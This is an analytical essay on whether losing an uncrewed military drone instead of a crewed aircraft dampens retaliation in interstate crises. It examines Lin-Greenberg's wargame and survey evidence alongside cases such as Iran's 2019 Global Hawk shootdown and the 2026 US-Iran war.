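# Uncrewed Military Systems and Escalation: Does Losing a Machine Instead of a Crew Change a Crisis?

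## Why the cost of a loss might matter in a crisis

An uncrewed military system, or drone, is a vehicle with no person on board, whether an operator steers it from a distance or it partly directs itself. More than 80 countries now fly them for reconnaissance, airstrikes or both. When a rival destroys a drone, nobody on the owner's side dies. Political scientists disagree about how this affects a crisis. The owner may have less to avenge, which would make confrontations between states safer, but both sides also risk less by starting one, so confrontations would become more common.

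Two incidents near the border between Turkey and Syria in 2015 suggest why the cost of a loss might matter. On 16 October, Turkish jets shot down a drone that had flown about 3 km into Turkish airspace and held its course after three warnings. Russia, whose air force was then bombing rebels in Syria, did not visibly respond. On 24 November, Turkish jets shot down a crewed Russian attack jet in the same area. Both men on board ejected, rebels shot one dead as he parachuted, and a Russian marine died trying to recover the crew. Russia responded within a day by heavily bombarding rebel-held ground near the crash site. The strikes then shifted to the Turkish border and hit convoys of aid trucks coming from Turkey, according to Casagrande's *Russian Airstrikes in Syria* (2015), a bulletin of the Institute for the Study of War. Russia also sent long-range air defence missiles to its Syrian base.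 On 28 November, according to the American Society of International Law, it banned charter flights and package holidays to Turkey, ended visa-free travel and stopped employers from extending the contracts of Turkish workers.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with this pair of cases and treats the October drone as Russian, though this is not certain. An American official suspected a Russian origin, but Reuters' *Turkey shoots down drone near Syria, US suspects Russian origin* quoted the Russian defence ministry as saying that all its drones were operating "as planned". *Turkish PM Davutoglu says downed drone was Russian-made* (Pamuk and Butler, 2015) reported that, three days later, the Turkish prime minister said Moscow had disowned the aircraft and that it might have belonged to the Syrian government or a Kurdish militia. If he was right, Russia had no loss to avenge, so its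 inaction did not show restraint. If Russia was lying, it could do so only because Turkey had no captured or dead pilot to show. The incidents also differed in other ways, since the November one killed a second man during the rescue and followed weeks of Turkish warnings about Russian incursions. The contrast between them is therefore only suggestive.

### Crisis, escalation and retaliation

A crisis is a confrontation between states that could turn into war but has not. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity (vertical escalation) or geographical scope (horizontal escalation). In 1965, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder with 44 rungs. The lowest is "ostensible crisis", political and diplomatic gestures come next, and war between states is much higher up. Whether an act counts as escalation depends on how the other side interprets it, so an act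 that could pass unnoticed in a quiet year can look like a provocation in a tense one.

Retaliation is a state's response to an attack on its forces, and it can range from a diplomatic protest to an armed strike. It need not escalate a crisis much. The death of a Russian pilot, for example, did not bring Russia and Turkey close to the top of Kahn's ladder. Russia's sanctions of November 2015 sit low on the ladder. Its bombing of rebels whom Turkey backed sits higher, but Russia did not attack Turkey itself, and its foreign minister said the country had "no intention of fighting a war with Turkey". Reuters' *Russia, Turkey refuse to back down in row over jet downing* (2015) called the response "carefully calibrated".

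In an incident of this kind, one government decides whether to send an aircraft, its rival decides whether to shoot it down, and the first government then decides whether and how to retaliate. These decisions affect one another, because a commander who expects a mild response has less reason to hold fire. In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) makes a prediction about each decision. States with drones will launch more military operations, act more aggressively toward a rival's drones than toward its crewed aircraft, and respond more mildly to the loss of their own drones.

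### What a loss costs

When an aircraft is shot down, its owner can lose lives and money and face political trouble. These often happen together, so they are easy to confuse. Deaths cause political trouble by angering the public, which can turn against the leaders who ordered the mission, although some scholars hold that voters care more about whether an operation succeeds. Political trouble can also arise without a death. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, the United States could no longer deny the flight. Autocrats face political risk too, since the people who keep them in power can punish them for a military blunder, but researchers know less about how their governments weigh casualties.

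Taking the crew out removes the risk that they will be killed or captured, but it does not always save money. An uncrewed aircraft is called "attritable" if it is cheap enough that its owner expects to lose many and can replace them. The US Air Force developed the XQ-58 combat drone under a programme with that word in its name. The one-way attack drone is the extreme case, because it destroys itself on its target and its owner expects to lose every one it launches. Commonweal, an American magazine, puts the cost of producing a Shahed, an Iranian drone of this type, at $35,000 or less. The other prices below come from Lin-Greenberg's two studies.

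| Aircraft | People on board | Price of one |
|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk, US Navy reconnaissance drone | none | $130 million |
| F-35 fighter | 1 | $115.5 million |
| MC-12 reconnaissance plane | 4 | $17 million |
| MQ-1 Predator drone | none | just over $4 million |
| XQ-58 combat drone | none | $2 million (expected) |
| Shahed one-way attack drone | none | $35,000 or less |

The Global Hawk that Iran shot down in 2019 cost more than seven times as much as an MC-12 carrying four people, and Iran could build some 3,700 Shaheds for the same money. A government that tolerates the loss of a Global Hawk does so because nobody died, despite the expense, but it may tolerate the loss of a Shahed simply because the drone is cheap. Cost also matters to the side that fires. Shooting down a Global Hawk destroys a rare and valuable machine, while an interceptor missile fired at a Shahed can cost up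 to $3 million, about 85 times the price of the drone. And because the Shahed is on its way to hit something, shooting it down is self-defence, which gives its owner little to retaliate for. Most of the research on retaliation concerns reconnaissance drones that their owners wanted back.

### If force is cheaper, is there more of it?

Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera, two American theorists of international relations, argued that conflict becomes more likely when leaders believe they can attack without losing much and conquer easily. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps applied the idea to drones in 2014. According to a review of their book *Drone Warfare*, they argue that the financial savings from drones matter less than the political benefits at home, because a democratic government that fights with drones avoids bad publicity from its own casualties. This is a moral hazard, meaning that people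 take more risks when they do not bear the consequences.

As an invented example, suppose leaders value a reconnaissance flight at 8 and put the chance of a shootdown at one in ten. If they count the loss of a crew as 100, the expected loss is 10, and they keep the aircraft on the ground. If they count the loss of a drone as 20, the expected loss is 2, and they send it. If the rival then fires more readily because it expects a mild response, and the chance of a shootdown rises to three in ten, the expected loss is 6, and leaders still send the drone. Flights and shootdowns have both become more common, though neither side has miscalculated. This example assumes that the drone does the job as well as the crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg found that when it does not, officials and members of the public usually accept the risk to a crew.

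Evidence for the moral hazard is mostly indirect. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current affairs, cites American counterterrorism between 2011 and 2013. Officials said they preferred to capture suspects, yet US forces tried to capture high-profile suspects three times and carried out 200 drone strikes. The figures fit the argument, but those strikes hit armed groups that had little ability to shoot down drones or retaliate against the United States, as a state with air defences and an army could.

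Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made the cost argument more exact and showed that it is incomplete. He asked why states fight when war costs both of them something and they could agree on the likely result beforehand. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and war would cost each side 10. Each can expect 50 minus 10, or 40, from fighting, so each prefers any settlement that gives it more than 40. Any split that gives the first state between 40 and 60 also leaves the second more than 40, so both prefer it to war. In general, if the first state wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs, as shares of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both prefer a settlement that gives the first state a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

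If drones cut the first state's cost of war from 10 to 2, it can expect 48 from fighting, and the range of acceptable splits shrinks to between 48 and 60. If the existing split is 45 to 55, the first state would now rather fight than keep it. But the second state can expect only 40 from war, so it would do better to concede a few points. If both sides know these values, they agree on a new split without fighting. The lower cost of war gets the first state a better bargain, but the narrower range does not cause a war by itself.

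War also requires something that stops the two states from finding or keeping a deal, such as private information. Suppose that the second state makes a single offer without knowing whether the first state's cost of war is 10 or 2. An offer just above 40 would leave the second state nearly 60, but the first state will accept it only if its cost is 10, and will otherwise fight. The first state will accept an offer just above 48 in either case, which leaves the second state nearly 52. If war would cost the second state 10, the lower offer is the better choice as long as the second state thinks the chance of facing a low-cost rival is below 40 percent. If drones cut its own cost to 2 as well, that threshold rises to about 67 percent. So when a state is unsure of its rival's costs, a lower cost of war does make it more willing to risk a refusal. It can't find out those costs by asking, because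 a rival with high costs gains by pretending that they are low.

The other obstacle is an inability to commit. Both sides may prefer a deal to war, but one expects its rival to break the deal later, for instance because the rival is growing stronger. Fearon also allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide, but Powell (2006) argued that this is a commitment problem too.

This model may apply only loosely to the loss of a single aircraft. In it, states weigh the costs of a whole war against the value of what they are disputing, and sparing a few crews on patrol changes those costs very little. Fearon also treats each state as a single actor, so he leaves out the gap between leaders who choose force and citizens who bear the burden, which is the basis of Kaag and Kreps's argument.

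### Remote-controlled restraint

The cost argument explains a good deal about how force begins but much less about what happens after the first shot. Lin-Greenberg studies what happens next. His hypothesis, remote-controlled restraint, is that a state responds less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft in the same situation. He gives two reasons.

One reason is that leaders consider the future effects of retaliating. A state retaliates to weaken the attacker, deter the next attack, and avoid a reputation for letting attacks pass. Leaders who reason this way try to match their response to the harm, because a larger response invites a larger counter-response. If they judge the harm to be small, a small response, or none, is enough. Richard Smoke, an early scholar of escalation, wrote of a "saliency criterion", a level of injury below which an act does not call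 for escalation. Lin-Greenberg suggests that many attacks on drones fall below it.

The other reason is anger about what has already happened. People who want revenge care less about the consequences for themselves, and a killed or captured crew makes people want it far more than wreckage does. A retired Chinese colonel told Lin-Greenberg that "losing a machine is not the same as losing a life". Nobody has to fly into hostile territory to rescue a drone, either, whereas a second Russian died during the rescue in November 2015. The owner can also keep quiet about the loss. In 2015 the Pentagon took months to admit that Syrian forces had shot down one of its Predators.

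A government that has lost a $130 million drone, or one of only a few it owns, has a military reason to stop the next attack even if nobody is angry. Calculation should therefore produce some response to such a loss, while anger should produce very little.

The Cold War record loosely fits the hypothesis. The Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones. The United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones among them, even after its rivals had publicly displayed the wreckage. When North Korea shot down a crewed reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, Washington mobilised forces on a large scale. Lin-Greenberg wrote in 2019 that he knew of no case in which major escalation had followed an attack on a drone. This is limited evidence, because by his own account most losses of crewed aircraft in those years led only to stern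 diplomatic notes. He therefore turned to wargames, in which every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed military strikes and no team that lost a drone did.

Sceptics argue that leaders may send drones only where little is at stake, so the mild responses to losing them would reflect the mission rather than the absence of a crew. Lin-Greenberg answers that China flies drones over disputed waters and that the United States has deployed them to the Baltics. These examples show that countries use drones in important places, but not that leaders would have sent a crew on the same flights.

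### Two arguments about different decisions

The cost argument concerns the decision to send an aircraft, while remote-controlled restraint concerns the decision to retaliate, so both can be true. Lin-Greenberg holds that both are. In 2019 he expected drones to bring "more, but milder conflicts", and in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) he still argues that drones make conflict more frequent and each operation less likely to escalate.

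That last claim is about a single operation, but a government worried about war needs to know the total risk. This depends on how many flights there are, how often a flight ends in a shootdown, and how often a shootdown leads to serious escalation. Suppose that drones triple the number of flights and make each one five times as likely to be shot down. Shootdowns then rise fifteenfold, and restraint must make each one fifteen times less likely to escalate just to keep the total risk the same. Restraint may also weaken as losses mount. Lin-Greenberg himself expects that repeated attacks could bring harsher replies, and that a state with a small fleet would reach that point sooner than one with a large fleet.

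## Experiments on how people respond to a shootdown

No two real shootdowns differ only in whether someone was on board, so Lin-Greenberg used fictional ones. In November 2017 he ran a seminar wargame, an exercise in which a team plans its response to a scripted scenario with no opposing team. His 28 players had military backgrounds. Half were enlisted, and about a third had worked with drones. He divided them into seven teams of three to five.

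### The Katunia wargame

In the scenario, two invented Central Asian states, Dakastan, an American ally, and its autocratic neighbour Katunia, are in a dispute over a border region with oil reserves. A Katunian missile shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft on Dakastan's side of the border, and wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. Three read that it was an MC-12 carrying four Americans, that all four had died, and that Katunian television had shown their remains. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to advise its commander on what to do about the wreckage and whether and how to retaliate.

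All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes. None of the four teams that lost a drone did, but all of them responded. One proposed a public condemnation and moved later flights further from the border. Another wanted the United Nations to condemn Katunia, and threatened sanctions unless Katunia withdrew its air defences from the border. It also planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened armed retaliation for any further attack. A third combined a formal protest with a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth first agreed to destroy the missile site, but feared escalation and instead planned a show of force, moving forces in plain view without attacking.

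The drone teams did not think the wreckage was worth much risk, although the published accounts differ. Lin-Greenberg (2019) wrote in *Game of Drones* that no drone team took steps to recover it, but in the 2022 article one team was willing to recover or destroy it "if easy".

Among the teams that lost a crew, one chose to bomb aircraft hangars, hoping to damage Katunia's forces without killing many people. Another chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace, overruling one member who wanted to position forces first and another who wanted to destroy a whole company of missile sites. The remaining team held off on punitive strikes and would attack only threats that hampered the recovery of the bodies, according to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation. That plan was milder than the headline result suggests.

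The mood also differed. Players who had lost a drone joked about it and did not speak of punishing Katunia. One asked "Where do you bury the survivors?" and another suggested sending Katunia a bill. On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel announced that "the gloves are off". But angry talk did not always lead to a harsher plan. The officer who said "If they shot down our service members, we retaliate" was on the team that held off on punitive strikes.

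The theory's prediction about reputation was less accurate. Lin-Greenberg expected teams that lost a drone to worry little about looking weak, but three of the four raised the issue, as did two of the three that lost a crew. The drone teams feared that doing nothing would invite more attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft. Six of the seven teams also worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation. The two groups shared many concerns, but the drone teams thought threats and shows of strength were enough to deter Katunia, while the others mostly wanted to damage its forces.

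The drone teams were calm partly because the machine had little value. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and another joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force retire its old drones. An officer who opposed going after the wreckage said the United States could send in special forces or carry out a strike if it had lost "an extremely sensitive aircraft". These players might have responded differently to the loss of a rare and advanced drone.

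### What seven teams can show

The split between the teams could be luck. Suppose three of the seven teams would have attacked Katunia regardless of what they had lost. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three about 3 percent of the time.

This evidence looks fairly strong, but its strength depends on which teams are counted as retaliating. If we exclude the team that planned strikes only to protect the recovery, two teams retaliated, and the probability that both would by chance be among the three that lost a crew is 1 in 7. If the drone team that first agreed to strike had kept to its plan, four teams would have attacked, and the probability that they would by chance include all three that lost a crew is 4 in 35. With so few teams, one team's change of mind greatly affects the result. A single forceful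 officer may also decide a team's response, since senior members of another drone team quickly talked down a proposal to retaliate.

Lin-Greenberg makes no statistical claims about the wargame. He wrote in 2019 that an ideal version would include hundreds of games, and that a handful can only reveal trends. Participants were also not assigned to teams entirely at random. Four people arrived without registering, and he made them a separate team instead of spreading them among the others. He says this team had a similar mix of ranks and services to the other teams, but its members may have resembled one another in ways he did not record.

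The order of play is a bigger problem. Each team worked through several scenarios, and in one of them an armed Katunian aircraft flew towards the American base without answering its radio. The schedule in the appendix to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation shows that all three teams that lost a crew had already dealt with this intruder, while none of the four that lost a drone had. He told players to imagine that two or three months had passed between scenarios, but the teams that lost a crew had just spent half an hour treating Katunia as a threat, which may account for some of their aggression. He varied the order to guard against such effects, but the order matched the type of aircraft lost, so their effects cannot be separated.

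The aircraft also differed in more than whether they had a crew. The MC-12 cost about four times as much as a Predator, though the price probably mattered little to the teams that lost one, since Lin-Greenberg reports that they never mentioned money. Those teams also had to respond to four deaths and recover the bodies. The game cannot show whether they were reacting to the deaths or to Katunia having fired on people at all.

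### When the pilot survives

A survey experiment, which randomly gives respondents different versions of the same story, can partly separate these explanations. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation describes one with 78 officers, nearly all from the Air Force and most of them majors. They read that a militarily strong regional power had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft on a routine flight in international airspace. The aircraft was either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2 whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers then chose one of five responses, which he scored from 1 to 5: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site.

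Among officers who read about the loss of a drone, 36.9 percent wanted a military response, meaning a show of force or an airstrike, compared with 80.9 percent of those who read about the death of a pilot. The share among officers who read about a captured or rescued pilot was between these two figures.

He had asked the same question of 1,609 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half read that the rival was militarily weak, and half read that it was strong. The table combines the two groups.

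| Loss | Officers: average score | Officers: military response | Officers: airstrike | Public: average score | Public: military response | Public: airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3.11 | 7 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 2.57 | 20% | 8% |
| U-2, pilot rescued | 3.68 | 10 of 19 | 6 of 19 | 3.22 | 36% | 16% |
| U-2, pilot captured | 3.74 | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 3.44 | 50% | 21% |
| U-2, pilot killed | 4.24 | 17 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 3.49 | 47% | 27% |

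The dissertation gives an average of 3.865 for the officers who read about a rescued pilot, but their answers average 3.68, which matches the estimate in its appendix. Using 3.865 would wrongly put the average for a rescued pilot above the average for a captured one.

Lin-Greenberg concludes that officers see drones and crewed aircraft as fundamentally different, because they responded more strongly to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued. The answers of these 78 officers are only weak evidence for this. Their responses to a lost drone differed significantly, in the statistical sense, from their responses to a pilot's death, but not from their responses when the pilot survived. Almost the same number chose an airstrike for a drone, a captured pilot and a rescued pilot, and the number rose sharply only when the pilot died. In Lin-Greenberg's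 2022 article, a larger sample of 158 officers also chose stronger responses on average when the pilot survived than when the aircraft was a drone.

Among officers who read about a dead pilot, 65 percent gave the need to show resolve or protect American interests as the main reason for their choice. In each of the other groups, including those who read about a lost drone, 42.1 percent did. None of the 78 officers explained their choice by calling the shootdown a low-stakes event, and few mentioned emotions. One lieutenant colonel wrote that whether the aircraft had a crew "should be immaterial to the policy response".

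Four of the 19 officers who lost a drone (21.1 percent) still chose an airstrike, but no drone team in the wargame ended up recommending one. Officers answered the survey alone, whereas in the wargame teammates talked some players out of retaliating. The drones also differed, and a Global Hawk is far more valuable than a Predator. Neither experiment can show which of these differences mattered.

The public's answers support much more firmly the idea that people treat drones differently even when nobody dies. The average score was 0.66 points higher when a pilot was shot down and rescued than when a drone was lost, and 0.92 points higher when the pilot died. So about 70 percent of the difference between losing a drone and losing a pilot was present even when the pilot survived. Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing on a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that people attribute the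 pilot's survival to luck. He also suggests that they may have assumed the crewed aircraft cost more. The survey gave no prices, so it cannot rule this out.

Members of the public chose milder responses than the officers after every type of loss. Even when the pilot died, only about a quarter chose an airstrike. After the loss of a drone, the most common choice was a diplomatic protest, and 15 percent wanted no action. About 37 percent of those who read about a drone said they chose their response because little was at stake (one wrote, "No Blood, No Foul"). None of the officers gave that reason. The rival's strength mattered much less than the type of aircraft, changing the average response by at most 0.16 points. *Proliferated Drones*, a survey by the Washington research institute CNAS, similarly found that 23 percent of Americans would shoot down a rival's aircraft after losing a drone,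 compared with 64 percent after losing a crewed aircraft.

The average scores call for some caution because they count the step from a protest to sanctions as equal to the step from a show of force to an airstrike, though an airstrike could start a war. The scale also stops at a limited strike on one missile site. More than half of the officers who read about a dead pilot chose that option, and some might have chosen a stronger response if one had been offered, so the survey may understate the difference a death makes.

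### One incident at a time

*The Remote Revolution* (2025) relies on the same 28 players and 1,609 members of the public, as Alnajar points out in a critical review. It also draws on other surveys and on histories of American and Israeli operations. One of its cases fits the finding about pilots who survive. In February 2018, Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences after losing an F-16 fighter whose pilots survived. One case cannot show what Israel would have done after losing a drone.

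The book also revisits the U-2 incident of 1960, which caused a summit between Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev to collapse. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports Lin-Greenberg's plausible but untestable claim that the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone, because there would have been no pilot in a Soviet prison.

The publisher of Lin-Greenberg's book says his findings "conclusively prove" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. Lin-Greenberg is more cautious in the book itself, where, according to MIT News, he calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and says that drones do not prevent war. Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg's evidence concerns individual incidents, but his policy advice assumes that drones reshape whole conflicts.

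In the wargame, Katunia never responds to what the teams do, so the game records only their first move. The drone team that planned to send fighter escorts would have put pilots within range of the missiles that had just destroyed a drone. It had also threatened armed retaliation for the next attack. This plan counts as restraint in the game, but if Katunia had fired again, the team might have had to choose between carrying out its threat and backing down.

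All the players and respondents were American, and the United States can replace a lost drone more easily than most countries. The players were also planners who advise on retaliation, but elected leaders would usually decide in a real crisis. Lin-Greenberg recommends repeating the games with civilian officials and with players from other countries.

The experiments provide even less evidence about cheap drones. No version of the wargame or the shootdown surveys varied the drone's price independently of whether the aircraft had a crew, and none varied how many drones the owner had left or had already lost. The results are therefore evidence about the absence of a crew, but they cannot show how a government would respond to losing its tenth drone in a month or one it never expected to recover.

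## Iran's downing of an American Global Hawk in June 2019

In June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed an American Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. President Donald Trump had to decide whether to retaliate, the choice that Lin-Greenberg had put to the players in his wargames.

For weeks, the two countries had been close to fighting. Trump had left the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme a year earlier. In early May he tightened sanctions on Iranian oil sales and sent reinforcements to the region, including an aircraft carrier and B-52 bombers. On 13 June explosions damaged two oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman. Washington blamed Iran, which denied it. A Middle East analyst quoted in *Trump Says Iran Made ‘Big Mistake’ Shooting Down U.S. Drone* (Shahla, Fattah and Talev, 2019) found the frequency of attacks worrying, though most were still minor.

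American drones had already come under fire twice that month. On 6 June Houthi rebels in Yemen shot down an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, and Washington said Iran had helped them. A week later Iran fired a missile at another Reaper that was watching one of the damaged tankers, but failed to bring it down. The United States did not launch a strike in response to either attack.

The missile hit the Global Hawk at about 4 a.m. on 20 June. The drone's location mattered because Iran could claim self-defence only if the drone had entered its airspace. Iran's foreign minister published coordinates inside Iranian territorial waters, and the Revolutionary Guards, who fired the missile, said the drone had ignored several warnings. The American air commander in the region said it had been 34 km from the nearest Iranian land, well beyond the 22 km limit of territorial waters. Iran displayed wreckage that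 it said came from its own waters but released no evidence of this. The War Zone's *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019) judged that the published images favoured the American account.

Trump's first public comments were mixed. He wrote that Iran had made "a very big mistake", then told reporters that someone "loose and stupid" might have fired by mistake. According to The Iran Primer, a site run by the United States Institute of Peace, he added that nobody had been in the drone and that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

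### The strike that Trump called off

That evening, military advisers settled on a plan to hit three sites in Iran. Officials said the targets included radars and missile batteries, and that the attack would come just before dawn to reduce the risk to people. Trump says he asked how many would die, and a general told him 150. He then cancelled the strike because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

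Accounts differ on how far the operation had gone. Officials told the *New York Times* that planes were in the air when the order to stand down came, but Trump told NBC that they had not taken off. Officials also said he had approved the strikes and then changed his mind, but he said he never gave final approval. The War Zone doubted that he heard a casualty estimate only at the last moment. If he had heard it earlier, the estimate of 150 deaths may not have been what changed his mind.

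It is also unclear who wanted the strike. Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann (2019), in *‘How Many People Will Be Killed?’*, reported that the national security adviser, John Bolton, pressed for one, to Trump's growing frustration, while the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson privately argued against war. According to RFE/RL's *Trump Confirms He Ordered, Then Halted U.S. Military Strikes On Iran*, a US official said the Pentagon had recommended the strikes. Another official, quoted in KETR's *Trump Says He Called Off Strike On Iran*, claimed "complete unanimity" among the president's advisers and defence leaders. These accounts are compatible if the opposition came from outside the administration. Besides Carlson, the opponents included Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, who warned Trump that he could "bumble" into a war.

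The United States responded in other ways. On 24 June Trump imposed sanctions on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump's vice-president had described them beforehand as an answer to both the shootdown and the tanker attacks. American officials told reporters that, on the night Trump cancelled the strike, US Cyber Command had attacked computers that the Revolutionary Guards used to control missile launches. Planning for that operation had begun before Iran shot down the drone, so it was not simply a substitute for bombing.

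### The aircraft that Iran spared

The day after the shootdown, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Guards' aerospace force, said an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board had entered Iranian airspace alongside the drone, "and we could have shot it down, but we did not". Iran's Fars news agency said the Guards held fire partly because there were people on board.

The Pentagon confirmed that a P-8 had been flying near the drone, but said it had stayed in international airspace and could not carry 35 people. The War Zone concluded from the American images that the P-8 had been slightly closer to Iran than the Global Hawk was. Iran therefore probably had a crewed target within reach. Its explanation is harder to check, because Hajizadeh gave it afterward, when Iran had good reason to look restrained.

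If he was telling the truth, the absence of a crew affected the crisis twice. It led Iran to target the Global Hawk, and then it gave Trump a reason not to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts both that uncrewed aircraft are more likely to be attacked and that their loss is less likely to provoke retaliation. Had the P-8 been the only American aircraft there, Iran might not have fired.

### Why Trump held back

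Trump's words support remote-controlled restraint quite directly. On the day of the shootdown, before he had a cancelled strike to justify, he pointed out that the drone had no crew, and he did so again afterwards. He thought 150 deaths were too many for an uncrewed aircraft, even though the US military put its price at $160 million, which is more than Lin-Greenberg's figure and well above the price of an F-35.

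Even so, the United States came close to bombing Iran over the loss of a drone. In the end, no drone team in the Katunia wargame recommended bombing another country. The near-strike seems more like a calculated attempt to prevent the next attack than a reaction out of anger.

Trump's stated reason also depended as much on the Iranian deaths he expected as on the fact that no Americans had died. He might have approved a plan that he expected to kill nobody. His remarks suggest that he would have accepted 150 deaths if Iran had killed an American crew, but he never had to make that choice. He also had other reasons to wait. On the day of the shootdown he said that he had campaigned on getting out of "endless wars", and he doubted whether Iran's leaders had ordered the attack.

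### Crewed losses in 1969 and 2018

Fifty years earlier, President Richard Nixon also decided against a strike, after an attack that killed 31 Americans. On 15 April 1969 a North Korean fighter shot down an EC-121, an American reconnaissance plane, about 150 km off the North Korean coast, killing everyone on board. Nixon sent warships, including several aircraft carriers, into the Sea of Japan and resumed reconnaissance flights within a week, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The EC-121 “Deep Sea 129” Shootdown*.

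Morton Halperin, who worked for the National Security Council at the time, recalled in an interview for KPBS (2010) that Nixon had decided to bomb the fighters' air base and had ordered a carrier into range. Nixon dropped the plan after he gave a press conference that many in Congress took as a sign of restraint and praised him for.

Fear of a wider war was also a major concern. *How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea?* (Wampler, 2010) includes declassified papers in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that even a limited strike might provoke North Korean retaliation. The United States was already fighting in Vietnam, and Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery. By the summer the Pentagon had drawn up nearly 25 options for future incidents, some of them nuclear. The deaths led to a much larger mobilisation and far more planning than the loss of the Global Hawk did, but in both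 cases a president considered air strikes and then called them off.

Israel did strike after losing an F-16 in February 2018. A Syrian missile hit the jet as it returned from a raid on a Syrian base. Israel said Iranians had used the base to control a drone that entered Israeli airspace. Both men on board the jet survived, and Israel responded with the attack on Syrian air defences that Alnajar mentions. The case differs from a shootdown on a reconnaissance patrol because Israel was already bombing Syria regularly. Destroying the missile batteries made its next raids safer, so it had a reason to strike besides retaliation.

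Israel struck after losing nobody, while Nixon did not strike after losing 31 people, so the number of dead cannot explain the difference. The other side's ability to retaliate is a better explanation. North Korea could have started a war that devastated Seoul, while Syria, weakened by seven years of civil war, could make no comparable threat.

### From the Global Hawk to Soleimani

The United States and Iran continued to clash after June 2019. In July, Trump said that an American warship had destroyed an Iranian drone in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran denied losing a drone, so it had nothing to avenge. Russia had similarly disowned the drone that Turkey shot down in 2015.

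The United States responded very differently when an American was killed. On 27 December 2019 rockets hit a base near Kirkuk in Iraq and killed Nawres Hamid, an American contractor. Washington blamed Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia backed by Iran, and two days later bombed five of its sites in Iraq and Syria, killing about 25 people. Supporters of the militia then broke into the American embassy compound in Baghdad. On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran the Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad. Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, killing none but leaving more than 100 with brain injuries. Hours later Iran's air defences, on alert for an American reply, mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board.

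Trump had refused to kill 150 people over a drone, but six months later he ordered strikes that killed about 25 after the death of one American, Nawres Hamid. This fits the idea that deaths drive retaliation. But the first strikes hit a militia, which could not respond as forcefully as Iran, and they followed a series of rocket attacks on bases that housed Americans. The decision to kill Soleimani also came after the attack on the embassy, so Hamid's death alone does not explain it.

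### Losses in the 2026 war

A drone was also among the last losses before the two countries went to war. On 3 February 2026 an American F-35 shot down an Iranian drone that had approached the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, while officials were reportedly preparing for talks, according to The War Zone's *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone*. The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes, not with Iranian retaliation for the drone.

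Losses in a war test the theory less well than losses in a crisis. A government at peace plainly escalates if it bombs a rival for shooting down an aircraft, but one that is already bombing its enemy every day may change nothing visible after a loss, and outsiders cannot tell which of its raids, if any, are retaliation. The United States lost dozens of Reapers, but a lack of separate reprisals would not be evidence of restraint.

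The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) counts 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October, including 49 drones, at least 45 of them Reapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the cost of the Reapers at more than $1.3 billion, or about $29 million each, and reports that some crashed because their operators lost contact with them.

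Iran had reportedly destroyed 11 to 13 Reapers by 3 April, when it first shot down crewed American aircraft in the war, according to the Long War Journal (2026). The crewed aircraft were an F-15E fighter with two people on board and an A-10 attack jet that was reportedly part of the search for them. During the rescue, American forces also destroyed two of their own transport planes and four of their own helicopters. The loss of the F-15E thus led to the loss of seven more aircraft, before counting any retaliation. The loss of a Reaper would not have prompted such a rescue because it has no crew on board.

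A ceasefire in April made the confrontation somewhat more like a crisis again, although both sides kept breaking it. On 25 May, during an exchange of fire, Iran claimed to have shot down another Reaper. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Hits Iranian Boats, Missile Sites; Iran Claims Drone Shootdown*, American commanders did not comment on the claim, and both governments said they were still honouring the ceasefire.

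The following weekend Iran shot down an American MQ-1, a much cheaper drone than a Global Hawk, and this time the United States bombed Iranian air defences and a ground control station. The US command said it was responding to Iranian actions that "included the shootdown" (quoted in Gambrell, 2026, *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites and downs missiles Tehran fired at troops*). Iran then fired two ballistic missiles towards bases in Kuwait that housed American troops. It said the American attack had hit a telecommunications tower and that it was retaliating.

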